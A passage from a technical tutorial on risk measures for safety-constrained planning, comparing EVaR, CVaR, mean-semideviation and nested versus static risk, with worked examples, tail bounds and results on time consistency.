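1. Take any z above 0. Whenever C is at least x, exp(zC) is at least exp(zx), and it is never negative. So E[exp(zC)] ≥ exp(zx) × P(C ≥ x), which means that P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[exp(zC)]/exp(zx).
2. Choose x so that the right-hand side equals 1−α. This gives x = (1/z) ln(E[exp(zC)]/(1−α)).
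3. C exceeds this x with probability at most 1−α, so VaR(C) ≤ x.

Every z gives an upper bound on VaR, and EVaR is the lowest of these bounds:

EVaR(C) = min over z > 0 of (1/z) ln(E[exp(zC)]/(1−α)).

Splitting the logarithm shows how EVaR relates to the entropic risk measure:

EVaR(C) = min over z > 0 of { Ent(C; z) + ln(1/(1−α))/z }.

The first term rises with z, from the expected cost towards the worst case. The second falls. At α = 0.95 its numerator is ln 20, or about 3.0. For the two policies of the running example, the bounds are:

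| z | ln(20)/z | Bound for policy A | Bound for policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299.6 | 300.6 | 306.2 |
| 0.067 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 97.1 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 97.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 99.8 |
| very large | near 0 | 10 | 100 |

Policy B's bound is lowest near z = 0.067, so its EVaR is about 97.1. Policy A's bound falls towards 10 as z grows but never reaches it, so the "minimum" in the definition is, strictly speaking, a limit. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) shows that a finite minimising z exists exactly when the worst possible cost has a probability below 1−α. Otherwise EVaR equals the worst possible cost.

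The search over z also restores positive homogeneity, which the entropic measure lacks. Doubling every cost has the same effect on exp(zC) as doubling z, and the search already covers every z, so EVaR(λC) = λEVaR(C). A designer chooses only α, which has no units, and doesn't have to match a risk-aversion parameter to the scale of the costs.

For a normal cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, E[exp(zC)] = exp(μz + σ²z²/2), so the bound is μ + σ²z/2 + ln(20)/z. It is lowest at z = √(2 ln 20)/σ, where it equals μ + σ√(2 ln 20). EVaR is therefore 2.448 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 for VaR and 2.063 for CVaR.

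The gaps widen for a heavier tail. An exponentially distributed cost with a mean of 1 has a VaR of 3.00, a CVaR of 4.00 and an EVaR of 5.74. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* gives explicit formulas for the EVaR of this distribution and several others, including the gamma and Poisson. Before that, researchers had an explicit formula only for the normal distribution.

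### The Kullback–Leibler envelope

EVaR is also a worst-case expectation. Its envelope contains every law Q whose relative entropy with respect to the model's law P, also called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, satisfies

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(Q/P)] ≤ −ln(1−α).

One half of the proof comes from the entropic measure's own representation. Ent(C; z) is the largest value of E_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P)/z, so every Q in the envelope satisfies

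E_Q[C] ≤ Ent(C; z) + KL(Q‖P)/z ≤ Ent(C; z) + ln(1/(1−α))/z.

This holds for every z, so no law in the envelope has an expected cost above EVaR. Multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(zC)/E[exp(zC)], with the minimising z, gives a law that attains this bound. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler prove that this law has a divergence of exactly −ln(1−α) and an expected cost equal to EVaR. For policy B, the reweighting raises the probability of the accident from 0.04 to 0.971.

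The envelopes also show why CVaR ≤ EVaR. A law in the CVaR envelope gives no outcome more than 1/(1−α) times its model probability. The logarithm of that ratio is then at most −ln(1−α) in every outcome, and so is its average, which is the divergence. Every law in the CVaR envelope is therefore in the EVaR envelope as well. Since VaR never exceeds CVaR,

VaR(C) ≤ CVaR(C) ≤ EVaR(C).

A policy that meets an EVaR limit therefore meets the same limit on CVaR and VaR. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) recommends EVaR as a conservative certificate for CVaR constraints for this reason. EVaR is the tightest bound that Chernoff's inequality provides. The paper also calls it the tightest coherent upper bound on CVaR, which cannot be right because CVaR is itself coherent.

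At level 0.95, a law in the CVaR envelope can make an accident at most 20 times as likely. The EVaR envelope limits only the average logarithm of the ratio of new to original probability, so a law in it can raise one small probability by much more. For example, an accident's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.02 in the CVaR envelope and to 0.534 in the EVaR envelope.

Limiting the average logarithm of the probability ratio helps when the simulator is slightly wrong at every step. Probability ratios multiply over an episode, so errors of 10% per step can take the real distribution outside the CVaR envelope within 32 steps. Divergences add, so if the simulator gives an event a probability of 0.5 at each step and the real probability is 0.55, the divergence grows by only 0.005 per step and takes about 598 steps to reach 3.0. Until then, an EVaR limit in the simulator guarantees that the real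 expected cost is at most d.

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) uses the EVaR envelope to choose the level α. A designer may find it hard to decide how cautious a system should be, but the system's uncertainty about its surroundings suggests how large a divergence to allow for, and that divergence determines α. Levels of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to divergences of 0.69, 3.0 and 4.6. The paper's method then uses sets based on the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another. Unlike the EVaR envelope, such a set can include laws that give positive probability to outcomes missing from the model.

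### An exponential bound on the tail

Suppose that EVaR(C) ≤ d and that z is the minimiser. Then E[exp(zC)] ≤ (1−α)exp(zd), and Chernoff's inequality gives

P(C ≥ x) ≤ (1−α) exp(−z(x − d)) for every x above d.

Each additional unit of cost divides the bound by exp(z). The bound falls much faster than under a CVaR limit, where it only halves when x doubles.

The formula looks less useful than it is, because z depends on the policy. If costs are never negative, though, z cannot be too small. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler use the reason in one of their proofs. E[exp(zC)] is then at least 1, so z times EVaR is at least ln(1/(1−α)), and z is at least ln(1/(1−α))/d. Putting this value into the bound gives

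P(C ≥ x) ≤ (1−α)^(x/d) for every x above d.

If there is no finite minimiser, C never exceeds d and the bound holds trivially. With d = 20 and α = 0.95, the probability of a cost of 40 or more is at most 0.0025, and that of a cost of 100 or more is at most 0.0000003. Under a CVaR limit of 20, these probabilities can be as high as 0.025 and 0.01.

EVaR addresses He and colleagues' objection that a loss can grow without limit while CVaR stays the same. Losses of 20, 100 and a million, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and one in a million, all have a CVaR of 20, but their EVaRs are 20, about 77 and about 258,000.

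Under an EVaR limit of 20, a policy may cause an accident with a cost of 100 at most about once in 39 million episodes. Few designers could verify such a low rate, and many would not need it. To allow the accident at a probability of 0.01, as a CVaR limit of 20 does, the designer has to raise the EVaR limit to about 77. But a policy with a cost of 77 in every episode also has an EVaR of 77, so it would pass. An EVaR limit loose enough to allow occasional accidents does little to restrain routine harm, so the designer also needs a separate limit on expected cost.

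### The search over entropic problems

Ahmadi-Javid proposed EVaR partly for its computational convenience. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* shows that a broad class of optimisation problems is intractable with CVaR but efficiently solvable with EVaR. Sums of independent costs are the simplest case. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

E[exp(z(C₁ + … + Cₙ))] = E[exp(zC₁)] × … × E[exp(zCₙ)].

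If each of n parts can take k values, the right-hand side needs only nk terms, while the total can take up to kⁿ values, and CVaR depends on the distribution of the total. In the ten-step example, each step has an incident with probability 0.04, and minimising one line of algebra gives an EVaR of 2.63, compared with a CVaR of 2.13. (That example is easy for CVaR too, because the total can only be a whole number from 0 to 10. The advantage matters when the parts have many different values.)

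The steps of an episode are rarely independent, but dynamic programming can take the place of the product. Suppose a designer wants the policy with the lowest EVaR. This means minimising over both policies and z, and the order of the two minimisations doesn't matter:

min over policies of EVaR(C) = min over z > 0 of { min over policies of Ent(C; z) + ln(1/(1−α))/z }.

For a fixed z, the inner problem is an entropic one. Let w(s) be the lowest achievable value of E[exp(zC)] for the cost still to come from situation s. If costs are undiscounted, w equals 1 at the end of the episode, and before that

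w(s) = min over actions of Σ P(next situation) × exp(z × cost of the step) × w(next situation).

An algorithm can solve this by working backwards, much as it would for expected cost. It then repeats the calculation for different values of z and keeps the policy with the lowest total.

Su and colleagues made this precise for undiscounted total costs, in problems with finitely many situations and actions where every policy eventually reaches an end state. They prove that some policy with the lowest EVaR is *stationary* and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, so randomizing or using the past cannot lower EVaR further. This does not hold for CVaR, because its best policy may have to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Hau and colleagues had already shown that the search also works for EVaR with discounted costs, but the policy then has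 to depend on the time step.

The algorithm tries finitely many values of z and comes within any chosen error δ of the optimum. Successive values are spaced so that ln(1/(1−α))/z falls by exactly δ each time. If the best z lies between two of them, using the lower one instead raises this second term by at most δ and cannot raise the entropic risk. The search starts at a z small enough that the best entropic risk is within δ of the best expected cost. It stops once the second term is at most δ, because a larger z could lower the objective by at most δ.

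The search can require solving many entropic problems. For a single policy with B's cost distribution and δ = 1, it would have to start near z = 0.0045 and try about 665 values. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simplicity over speed, and suggest skipping values that cannot yield the optimum. The entropic solutions do not depend on α, so a designer who wants policies for several levels of α can reuse most of the computation.

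They tested the algorithm on a small gambling problem. The player starts with some capital, can bet part of it each turn, and wins each bet with probability 0.68. The game ends when the player quits, goes broke or reaches a capital of 7. At a level of 0.8 (converted from their tail probability of 0.2), the best policy always quits at once. At 0.6 it bets one unit whenever it has more than one, so it finishes with either 1 or 7. At 0.3 and 0.1 it accepts the risk of going broke. Refusing such favorable bets at a level as low as 0.8 shows how cautious EVaR is. A single bet loses with probability 0.32, and at that level EVaR treats any worst outcome with a probability of at least 0.2 as certain.

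A later paper, *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), replaces the grid with a finite list of policies. The best entropic policy changes at only finitely many points as z increases, so the method finds those policies and minimises over z for each one. The paper also uses the policy with the lowest EVaR as an approximate solution to the harder problems of minimising VaR and CVaR. That policy's VaR and CVaR are no higher than its EVaR, so the lowest achievable EVaR is an upper bound on the lowest achievable VaR and CVaR.

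The method works only if the designer applies EVaR to randomness within the episode. If they apply it to uncertainty about the transition probabilities and average over everything else, the entropic problems no longer have a recursion. Benyamine and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the only law-invariant and monotone measures compatible with dynamic programming are the expectation, the worst case and the best case.

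There is also a gap between minimising EVaR and using it as a safety constraint. A designer usually wants the highest reward among policies with EVaR(C) ≤ d. For a fixed z, it is enough to require

E[exp(zC)] ≤ (1−α) exp(zd),

and a training algorithm can enforce this by subtracting a multiple of exp(zC) from the reward. But a cost of k already incurred multiplies the penalty on everything still to come by exp(zk), while it leaves the remaining reward unchanged. The best action therefore depends on the running total as well as on the situation, and the policy has to observe that total. Su and colleagues' theorem about stationary policies does not cover this problem. Their algorithm can still find the lowest EVaR that any policy achieves, and so whether the limit is attainable at all.

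### Heavy tails and rare extremes

EVaR is finite only if E[exp(zC)] is finite for at least one positive z. A lognormal cost, for example, has a finite mean, variance and CVaR, but its EVaR is infinite because, as Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler note, its exponential moments are infinite for every positive z.

The condition only has to hold for one suitable z. The policy that costs 1 at every step and continues with probability 0.99 has infinite entropic risk for every parameter above roughly 0.01. Its EVaR is finite, at about 572, because the minimising z is about 0.008, which is below that threshold.

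If an episode has a time limit and the cost per step has a cap, C cannot exceed some H, so EVaR is always finite, but it may depend heavily on H. An accident that brings C to H once in a million episodes makes EVaR at least 0.258H. Doubling the time limit could therefore double the measured risk of a policy whose behaviour has hardly changed.

Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show with an example how sensitive EVaR is to rare extremes. Suppose a policy costs n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 1 for every n. For n ≥ 20, its CVaR at 0.95 is 20, but its EVaR is at least n ln(20)/ln(n), which grows without limit as n increases.

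Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's priorities. EVaR suits a designer who cares about severity above all else, but it is surprisingly insensitive to how rare an accident is. An accident costing 100 has an EVaR of about 53 at a probability of 0.001 and about 26 at one in a million. Making the accident a thousand times rarer therefore roughly halves EVaR, while it divides CVaR by a thousand. This insensitivity seems wrong for most safety work, because engineers can often do nothing about accidents except make them less frequent.

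The same sensitivity makes EVaR hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000 episodes, an accident with a loss of 100 gives an EVaR estimate of 0 if it never occurs, about 53 if it occurs once and about 59 if it occurs twice. The corresponding CVaR estimates are 0, 2 and 4. The false record of one million that added about 20,000 to a CVaR estimate raises the EVaR estimate above 530,000.

Several measures between CVaR and EVaR avoid the worst of this. Ahmadi-Javid's 2012 paper already described a large class of coherent measures that contains both, obtained by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other divergences. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) reviews a related family that Pichler and Schlotter introduced in 2020. For an order r of at least 1, it can be written as

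min over t of { t + (E[((C − t)⁺)ʳ]/(1−α))^(1/r) }.

With r = 1, this is the minimisation formula for CVaR, and for bounded costs it approaches EVaR as r grows. It needs only a finite r-th moment, so the risk of a lognormal cost is finite. For the accident that costs 100 with probability 0.001, r = 2 gives about 13.9, between 2 for CVaR and 53 for EVaR.

### Mean-semideviation and its weight

Mean-semideviation starts from the other end, with the average. For an order p of at least 1 and a weight κ, it is

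ρ(C) = E[C] + κ (E[((C − E[C])⁺)ᵖ])^(1/p).

With p = 1, the second term is κ times the average amount by which C exceeds its mean, counting episodes below the mean as zero. With p = 2, it is like a standard deviation with those episodes again counted as zero. Mean-semideviation requires only a finite p-th moment, and it is coherent for κ between 0 and 1, as *Risk-Averse Classification* (2018) notes.

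The upper limit on κ comes from monotonicity. Suppose the cost of one outcome, with probability q, rises by a small amount ε. The mean rises by qε, so each excess above the mean shrinks by at most qε, and the semideviation falls by at most qε. The score therefore changes by at least (1−κ)qε, which is nonnegative if κ is at most 1.

With κ = 1.5 the axiom fails. A policy that costs 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise has a mean of 0.8 and an average excess of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so it scores 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 1.04. A policy that costs exactly 1 in every episode scores only 1, although it never costs less than the first. The axiom fails in the same way for any κ above 1. If the first policy instead costs 1 with probability 1−ε, it scores 1 − ε + κε(1−ε), which exceeds 1 when ε is small enough that κ > 1/(1−ε).

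So the semideviation fixes the flaw in mean-plus-variance only when its weight is small enough. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1997), in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean–Risk Models*, arrived at the semideviation from a different problem. It connects two approaches to comparing uncertain outcomes. Stochastic dominance had a sound axiomatic basis but no convenient way to compute a choice, while trading the mean off against a measure of risk was easy to compute and explain.

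Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2000), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, show that if the weight on the semideviation is no larger than the weight on the mean, a policy that optimises the mean–semideviation measure is efficient in terms of stochastic dominance. When the semideviation is of order 1 and outcomes are costs, this means that no other available policy has a CVaR at least as low at every level and lower at some. A policy that instead maximises reward subject to a semideviation limit may not be efficient in this sense.

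Terminology varies. *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures* (2018) uses "mean-semideviation" for a wider class, in which other functions can replace the positive part (…)⁺, and calls the standard version "mean-upper-semideviation". It notes that measures in the wider class are not coherent in general, because they can violate positive homogeneity.

### Order 1 as a mixture of the mean and CVaR

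Order-1 semideviation has a simple Kusuoka form. Write m for E[C], and let s be a share of episodes between 0 and 1. The worst s share contributes s × CVaR at level 1−s to the mean, so its total excess over m is s(CVaR₁₋ₛ(C) − m). This is largest when the share contains all the episodes that cost more than m and none that cost less. It then equals the average excess:

E[(C − m)⁺] = max over s in [0, 1] of s(CVaR₁₋ₛ(C) − m).

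Multiplying by κ and adding m gives

ρ(C) = max over s in [0, 1] of { (1−κs)E[C] + κs CVaR₁₋ₛ(C) }.

*Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) also derives its order-1 form from Kusuoka's theorem, and Pichler and Shapiro treat general orders. If κ is at most 1, both weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so each expression in braces is an average of CVaRs, and their maximum is coherent. If κ is above 1, the weight on the mean becomes negative when s is close to 1, and monotonicity again fails.

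The best s is the probability that C exceeds its mean. For policy B with κ = 1, s is 0.04 and the risk is 0.96 × 4 + 0.04 × 100 = 7.84. For policy A, s is 0.10 and the risk is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.9. The CVaR level therefore depends on the policy, and the designer cannot set it.

This adaptation gives little protection against rare accidents. Let m be the mean cost E[C]. If costs are never negative, (C − m)⁺ is at most C, so the average excess is at most m and the risk is at most (1+κ)m. With κ = 1, a limit of d on the order-1 measure therefore admits every policy with an expected cost of at most d/2 and rejects every policy with an expected cost above d. The spread of costs matters only for policies in between, where the limit favours steady costs over uneven ones.

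The envelope leads to the same conclusion, because no law in it makes an outcome more than 1+κ times as likely as in the model. With κ = 1 that factor is 2, so order-1 semideviation never exceeds CVaR at level 0.5, which is 2 for policy A and 8 for policy B. It can therefore protect against a faulty simulator only if the simulator understates no outcome's probability by more than a factor of two.

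Order 2 reacts more to severity. An accident that costs K with probability q has an order-2 semideviation of √q(1−q)K, which is much larger than qK when q is small. With κ = 1 and costs that are never negative, a limit of d implies

P(C ≥ x) ≤ (d/x)² for every x above d.

The semideviation is at least √P(C ≥ x) × (x − m), and the limit requires it to be at most d − m. Since (d − m)/(x − m) is never more than d/x, P(C ≥ x) is at most (d/x)². With d = 20, this bound is 0.04 for a cost of 100 and 0.0004 for a cost of 1,000. A CVaR limit of 20 at α = 0.95 gives bounds of 0.01 and 0.001 for the same costs. The order-2 bound is therefore looser than the CVaR bound for moderately large costs and tighter for costs above 400.

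### Choosing between the measures

The table compares the measures at α = 0.95 and κ = 1. The last column shows the highest permitted probability of an accident with a harm of 100 when each measure is limited to 20 and the policy causes no other harm.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | 100 with probability 0.001 | Normal cost: standard deviations above the mean | Highest accident probability under a limit of 20 |
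|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Semideviation, order 1 | 1.9 | 7.84 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.106 |
| Semideviation, order 2 | 3.85 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.031 |
| VaR | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.645 | 0.05 |
| CVaR | 10 | 80 | 2 | 2.063 | 0.01 |
| EVaR | 10 | 97.1 | 53.4 | 2.448 | 0.000000026 |

In the normal column, CVaR and EVaR differ by less than 0.4 standard deviations, but for the rare accident, EVaR is more than 25 times as large as CVaR. Comparing the measures only on normally distributed costs would miss this difference, which matters most for safety.

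EVaR suits severe harms, such as the release of a toxic chemical, where a larger accident is much worse even if it is much rarer. It also suits long episodes in which the simulator may be slightly wrong at every step. The designer needs a firm cap on the cost of an episode and a reason to trust the extreme episodes in the data. Without these, CVaR or the order-2 Rényi version is safer because a single record has less influence on the estimate.

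Order-1 semideviation suits routine harms that matter mostly in total, such as scraped paint, late deliveries or wear on a motor, where the designer cares mainly about the average but would rather avoid bad days. It is less sensitive to bad data than CVaR is: the false record of one million raises it by about 2,000, a tenth of the effect on CVaR. It also gives a training algorithm a useful signal from the start. For an accident costing 100 with probability q, it equals 100q(2−q), which falls whenever q does, while CVaR and EVaR both stay at 100 until q drops below 0.05. But it is a poor choice for catastrophes, because it gives them at most twice the weight they have in the expected cost.

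A designer who faces both kinds of harm can set two limits, such as 77 on EVaR and 5 on order-1 mean-semideviation. Policy A and a steady cost of 4 meet both limits, while policy B meets neither. A steady cost of 77 meets the EVaR limit but exceeds the mean-semideviation limit. An accident that costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 has an EVaR of about 534 and a mean-semideviation of about 2, so it exceeds only the EVaR limit.

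## What coherence leaves open: risk over time and randomised policies

The four axioms apply to random costs assessed at a single moment, before the episode starts. They leave open how to assess a policy that chooses its course of action at random, or a cost that becomes known gradually during the episode. One example shows that CVaR gives awkward results in both cases.

Situation P costs 5 for certain. Situation Q costs 50 with probability 0.005 and nothing otherwise. Each has a CVaR of 5 at α = 0.95, so each meets a limit of 5. Now let a fair coin decide between them. The cost is 50 with probability 0.0025, 5 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which gives

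CVaR = (0.0025 × 50 + 0.0475 × 5) / 0.05 = 7.25.

A policy that chooses at random between two acceptable policies can exceed the risk limit. The same problem arises when the randomness comes from the environment. For instance, if traffic determines which of two streets a car ends up on, a plan can be unacceptable at the start even though it is acceptable in every later situation.

### Mixing acceptable policies

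Under Q alone, accidents make up only a tenth of the worst 5% of episodes, and the rest are harmless. When half the episodes come from P, episodes from P with a cost of 5 replace the harmless ones, and the average cost of the worst 5% rises.

This is consistent with the convexity of CVaR, which concerns averaging two costs within each outcome. Half of P's cost plus half of Q's is 27.5 with probability 0.005 and 2.5 otherwise, and its CVaR is 5. With a coin toss, each episode incurs either P's full cost or Q's. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, point out that the toss adds a source of risk, so there is no reason to expect it to lower the total risk.

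They show that CVaR is *concave* in the distribution of the cost, which means that a mixture of two distributions has at least the average of their risks. The minimisation formula makes this easy to see. For any fixed reserve t, the bill t + E[(C − t)⁺]/(1−α) for the coin toss is the average of the two separate bills:

| Reserve | Bill for P | Bill for Q | Bill for the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
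| 0 | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 7.25 |

The best reserve is 5 for P and 0 for Q. The same reserve has to cover both in the coin toss, so the lowest bill for the toss is at least the average of their lowest bills.

Acciaio and Svindland prove the same for every law-invariant convex measure that is additive for comonotone costs, which includes all the spectral measures. They also construct a coherent measure, the largest of several averages, for which it fails. They show that expected cost is essentially the only law-invariant convex measure that is convex in the distribution. A law-invariant convex measure is never below the mean, and convexity in the distribution would also keep it at or below the mean for any cost with finitely many values, because such a cost is a mixture of constant costs.

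If costs are never negative, a policy that picks at random among any number of policies, each with a CVaR of at most d, has a CVaR of at most 2d. The worst 5% of all episodes includes some share of each policy's episodes. If that share is more than 5%, its average cost is at most d. If it is less than 5%, it contributes no more cost than that policy's own worst 5% would. Adding these contributions gives the 2d bound. A designer who wants to permit any randomisation can therefore keep the overall CVaR within d by limiting each policy's CVaR to d/2, though this is a crude remedy.

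Randomising between policies can raise the reward achievable under a constraint. Suppose the CVaR limit is 5, and the designer can choose between policy A, which earns 14 and has a CVaR of 10, and a harmless policy, which earns 10 and has a CVaR of 0. The limit allows A in only a quarter of the episodes, for an average reward of 11. Running A in half the episodes would earn 12 on average, but that mixture has a loss of 10 with probability 0.05, so its CVaR is 10 rather than 5, the average of the two policies' CVaRs. If the aim is only to minimise CVaR, randomising never helps, because the policy with the lower CVaR does at least as well as any mixture of the two.

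If two policies each satisfy a VaR limit, so does any random mixture of them. The probability that the mixture's cost exceeds d is a weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, so if neither is above 0.05, the average isn't either. The same holds for an entropic limit, which bounds E[exp(βC)], because the mixture's expectation is also a weighted average of the two policies' expectations.

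Coherence doesn't rule this property out. The expectile at level τ, which is coherent, is at most d exactly when

τE[(C − d)⁺] ≤ (1−τ)E[(d − C)⁺].

For a mixture of distributions, each side of the inequality is a weighted average of its values for the parts, so the inequality holds for the mixture if it holds for each part. At τ = 0.95, the expectiles are 5 for P, 4.36 for Q and 4.97 for the coin toss. The problem with mixtures is therefore a reason for caution with CVaR and the other spectral measures, rather than with coherence itself.

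A designer who tosses the coin once and deploys the chosen policy in every episode can check that policy directly against the limit. The problem arises when each episode involves a new toss, as it does for a policy with random actions.

### Static and nested risk

When the environment tosses the coin, the designer can apply CVaR in two ways. *Static risk* applies it once, at the start, to the cumulative cost, which gives 7.25. *Nested risk* works backwards, first applying CVaR to the remaining cost in each situation that can arise tomorrow, then applying it today to the resulting values. Both situations have a risk of 5 tomorrow, so the nested risk today is 5.

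Nested risk follows from a requirement called *time consistency*. Suppose two plans cost the same today, and the first is no riskier than the second in every situation that can arise tomorrow. Time consistency requires that the first be no riskier today. The recursion then takes three steps:

1. Let C′ be the cost from tomorrow on, and write ρₛ(C′) for its risk in situation s. Replace C′ with a cost R that equals ρₛ(C′) for certain whenever s arises.
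2. A certain cost has a risk equal to itself, by translation invariance and ρ(0) = 0. C′ and R therefore have the same risk in every situation tomorrow, and by time consistency they have the same risk today.
3. Translation invariance takes out today's known cost c, so ρ(c + C′) = c + ρ(R).

Monotonicity gives the converse. If one plan's risk is no higher than another's in every situation tomorrow, its R is never higher, so its nested risk today isn't higher either. Cialenco (2016) states the equivalence for bounded costs and identifies the recursion with the principle of dynamic programming.

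CVaR gives these static and nested values at α = 0.95:

| Cost | Static | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between P and Q | 7.25 | 5 |
| Cost of 1 that needs two successive failures, each with probability 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| Ten independent steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.04 | 2.13 | 8 |
| One accident costing 10.2, with probability 0.04 at each of two steps | 10.2 | 9.79 |

In the second row, the cost of 1 has an overall probability of 0.0016, so the static CVaR is 0.0016/0.05 = 0.032. For the nested value, the risk after a first failure is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so the risk today is 0.04 × 0.8/0.05 = 0.64.

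In the last row there is no further risk after the first accident, so the episode costs 10.2 with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0784. This policy satisfies a nested CVaR limit of 10 even though its cost exceeds 10 in 7.8% of episodes. A nested limit does not guarantee that the cost exceeds d in at most 5% of episodes, as a static CVaR limit of d at the same level does, so nested CVaR is not a more cautious version of static CVaR.

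Nested CVaR satisfies all four axioms as a measure of the whole cost, so coherence is no basis for choosing between the two. However, nested CVaR isn't law-invariant. If a cost of 1 occurs with probability 0.0016, its nested CVaR is 0.032 when a single event causes it, but 0.64 when it takes two failures in a row. A designer therefore cannot estimate nested risk from episode totals alone, and has to choose a new value of d.

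Nested VaR is a dangerous choice. It is 0 for the ten steps in the table, because each step has a VaR of 0 whatever happened before it.

### One allowance for the episode, or one for each step

CVaR is the worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions, so one can imagine an adversary who picks the distribution. Under static CVaR, the adversary can make any whole episode at most 20 times as likely. Under nested CVaR, the limit applies to each transition separately, so a sequence of two transitions can become up to 20 × 20 = 400 times as likely. This is how the probability of two successive failures rises from 0.0016 to 0.64.

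The static adversary can change probabilities in ways the nested one cannot. In the coin toss, it lowers the probability of Q from 0.5 to 0.05 and makes Q's accident certain. This raises the accident's probability within Q 200-fold, but its overall probability only 20-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.05. The nested adversary cannot do this because its cap of 20 applies at each step. Neither adversary's set of allowed probability distributions contains the other's, so either risk measure can be the larger.

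Giving the adversary a fresh allowance at each step makes nested CVaR extremely cautious about long chains of events. Suppose a harm of 1 requires ten successive failures, each with probability 0.05. The harm occurs about once in ten trillion episodes, yet its nested CVaR is 1, because the adversary can make every failure certain. The fresh allowance also prevents good luck at some steps from offsetting bad luck at others. Over 100 independent steps that each cause a harm of 1 with probability 0.05, the static CVaR of the total is about 9.9 and the nested CVaR is 100.

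Static and nested CVaR give similar values for a single rare accident. If an accident causes a loss of 100, ends the episode and has probability 0.0001 at each of 100 steps, the static CVaR is 19.9 and the nested CVaR is 18.1. The choice between them therefore matters most when harm accumulates or requires several things to go wrong.

If the designer is worried about bad luck under a trusted model, a single allowance for the whole run seems right, since nobody expects every step to go as badly as possible. A fresh allowance at each step makes more sense when the simulator could be badly wrong about any transition, and separately about each. Research on planning under uncertain probabilities calls sets with this step-by-step freedom *rectangular*. Grand-Clément explains that rectangularity lets adapted versions of the classical algorithms compute optimal policies efficiently. But a designer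 who adopts a rectangular set for this convenience may end up guarding against transition probabilities that nobody considers plausible.

*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures (2020)* develops the theory of nested measures for policies, including costs with no upper bound. It cites a proof that the only time-consistent measures are those that apply a static measure repeatedly.

### Why law invariance and time consistency rarely go together

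*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves that almost no risk measures both depend only on the distribution of the total cost and satisfy the recursion. The proof assumes that new randomness arrives at every step and that any loss with a positive probability has a positive risk. Under these assumptions, only the entropic family and its two limits, the expected cost and the worst case, qualify. A negative β is possible, but it describes a taste for risk and gives a measure that isn't convex. Of all these measures, only the expected cost and the worst case are coherent.

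Their proof builds every cost out of small coin tosses:

1. Take a toss that adds or subtracts a small amount ε. Law invariance and time consistency together imply that it has the same risk at every step, whatever has happened so far.
2. Find the β for which the entropic measure gives this toss the same risk. The two measures then agree on any sequence of such tosses that stops by a fixed deadline, because both satisfy the recursion.
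3. A running total of small tosses, stopped at suitable points, can come as close as one likes to any bounded cost distribution. As ε shrinks, monotonicity forces the two measures to agree on every bounded cost.

The attitude to one small toss thus fixes the attitude to everything else.

Kupper and Schachermayer note that under a law-invariant, time-consistent measure, the risk of a sum of independent costs is the sum of their risks. This helps explain why coherent measures fare so badly. If a coherent measure had this property, the sum of n independent copies of C would have risk nρ(C), and by positive homogeneity their average would have risk ρ(C). As n grows, the average settles at E[C] except in increasingly rare cases. So either ρ(C) is E[C], or the measure continues to give weight to those cases however rare they become, as the worst case does. The ten-step example shows that CVaR lacks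 this property, since the risk of the total is 2.13 but the separate risks sum to 8.

Under a weaker requirement, which Cialenco calls *weak acceptance consistency*, a plan that is acceptable in every situation tomorrow must also be acceptable today. For law-invariant measures, this is close to requiring that any mixture of acceptable distributions also be acceptable. *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (Lacker, 2015) connects consistency over time with the shape of the set of acceptable distributions. CVaR fails this test in the coin toss because it rejects a plan today that would be acceptable after either result. If this is a mistake, it is one of excess caution. CVaR does pass the reverse test, since a plan that is over the limit in every situation tomorrow is also over it today.

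Kupper and Schachermayer cite a theorem by Weber that any law-invariant convex measure that passes weak versions of both tests must be a *shortfall risk measure*. Such a measure sets the risk of C at the smallest m for which the expected value of some increasing function of C − m stays within a threshold. The expectile is a shortfall risk measure whose function has slope τ for costs above m and slope 1−τ for costs below it. A designer who wants a coherent measure that never rejects plans that will be acceptable in every later situation can therefore use an expectile.

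### Carrying the reserve through the episode

Static CVaR can also lead a planner to change its plan partway through. Suppose the car can avoid the gamble in situation Q by accepting a certain loss of 6. At the start, a plan to gamble in Q has a CVaR of 7.25 and a plan to take the safe option has a CVaR of 6, so a planner that minimises CVaR plans to take the safe option. Once the car reaches Q, the gamble has a CVaR of 5 and the safe option still has a CVaR of 6, so the planner switches to the gamble.

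An investor who reconsiders every morning has good reason to worry about such reversals. They matter less to a designer who trains a policy once, because the policy carries out the plan it has learnt. They matter again if the car replans as it drives or a supervisor rechecks the remaining risk at each stage.

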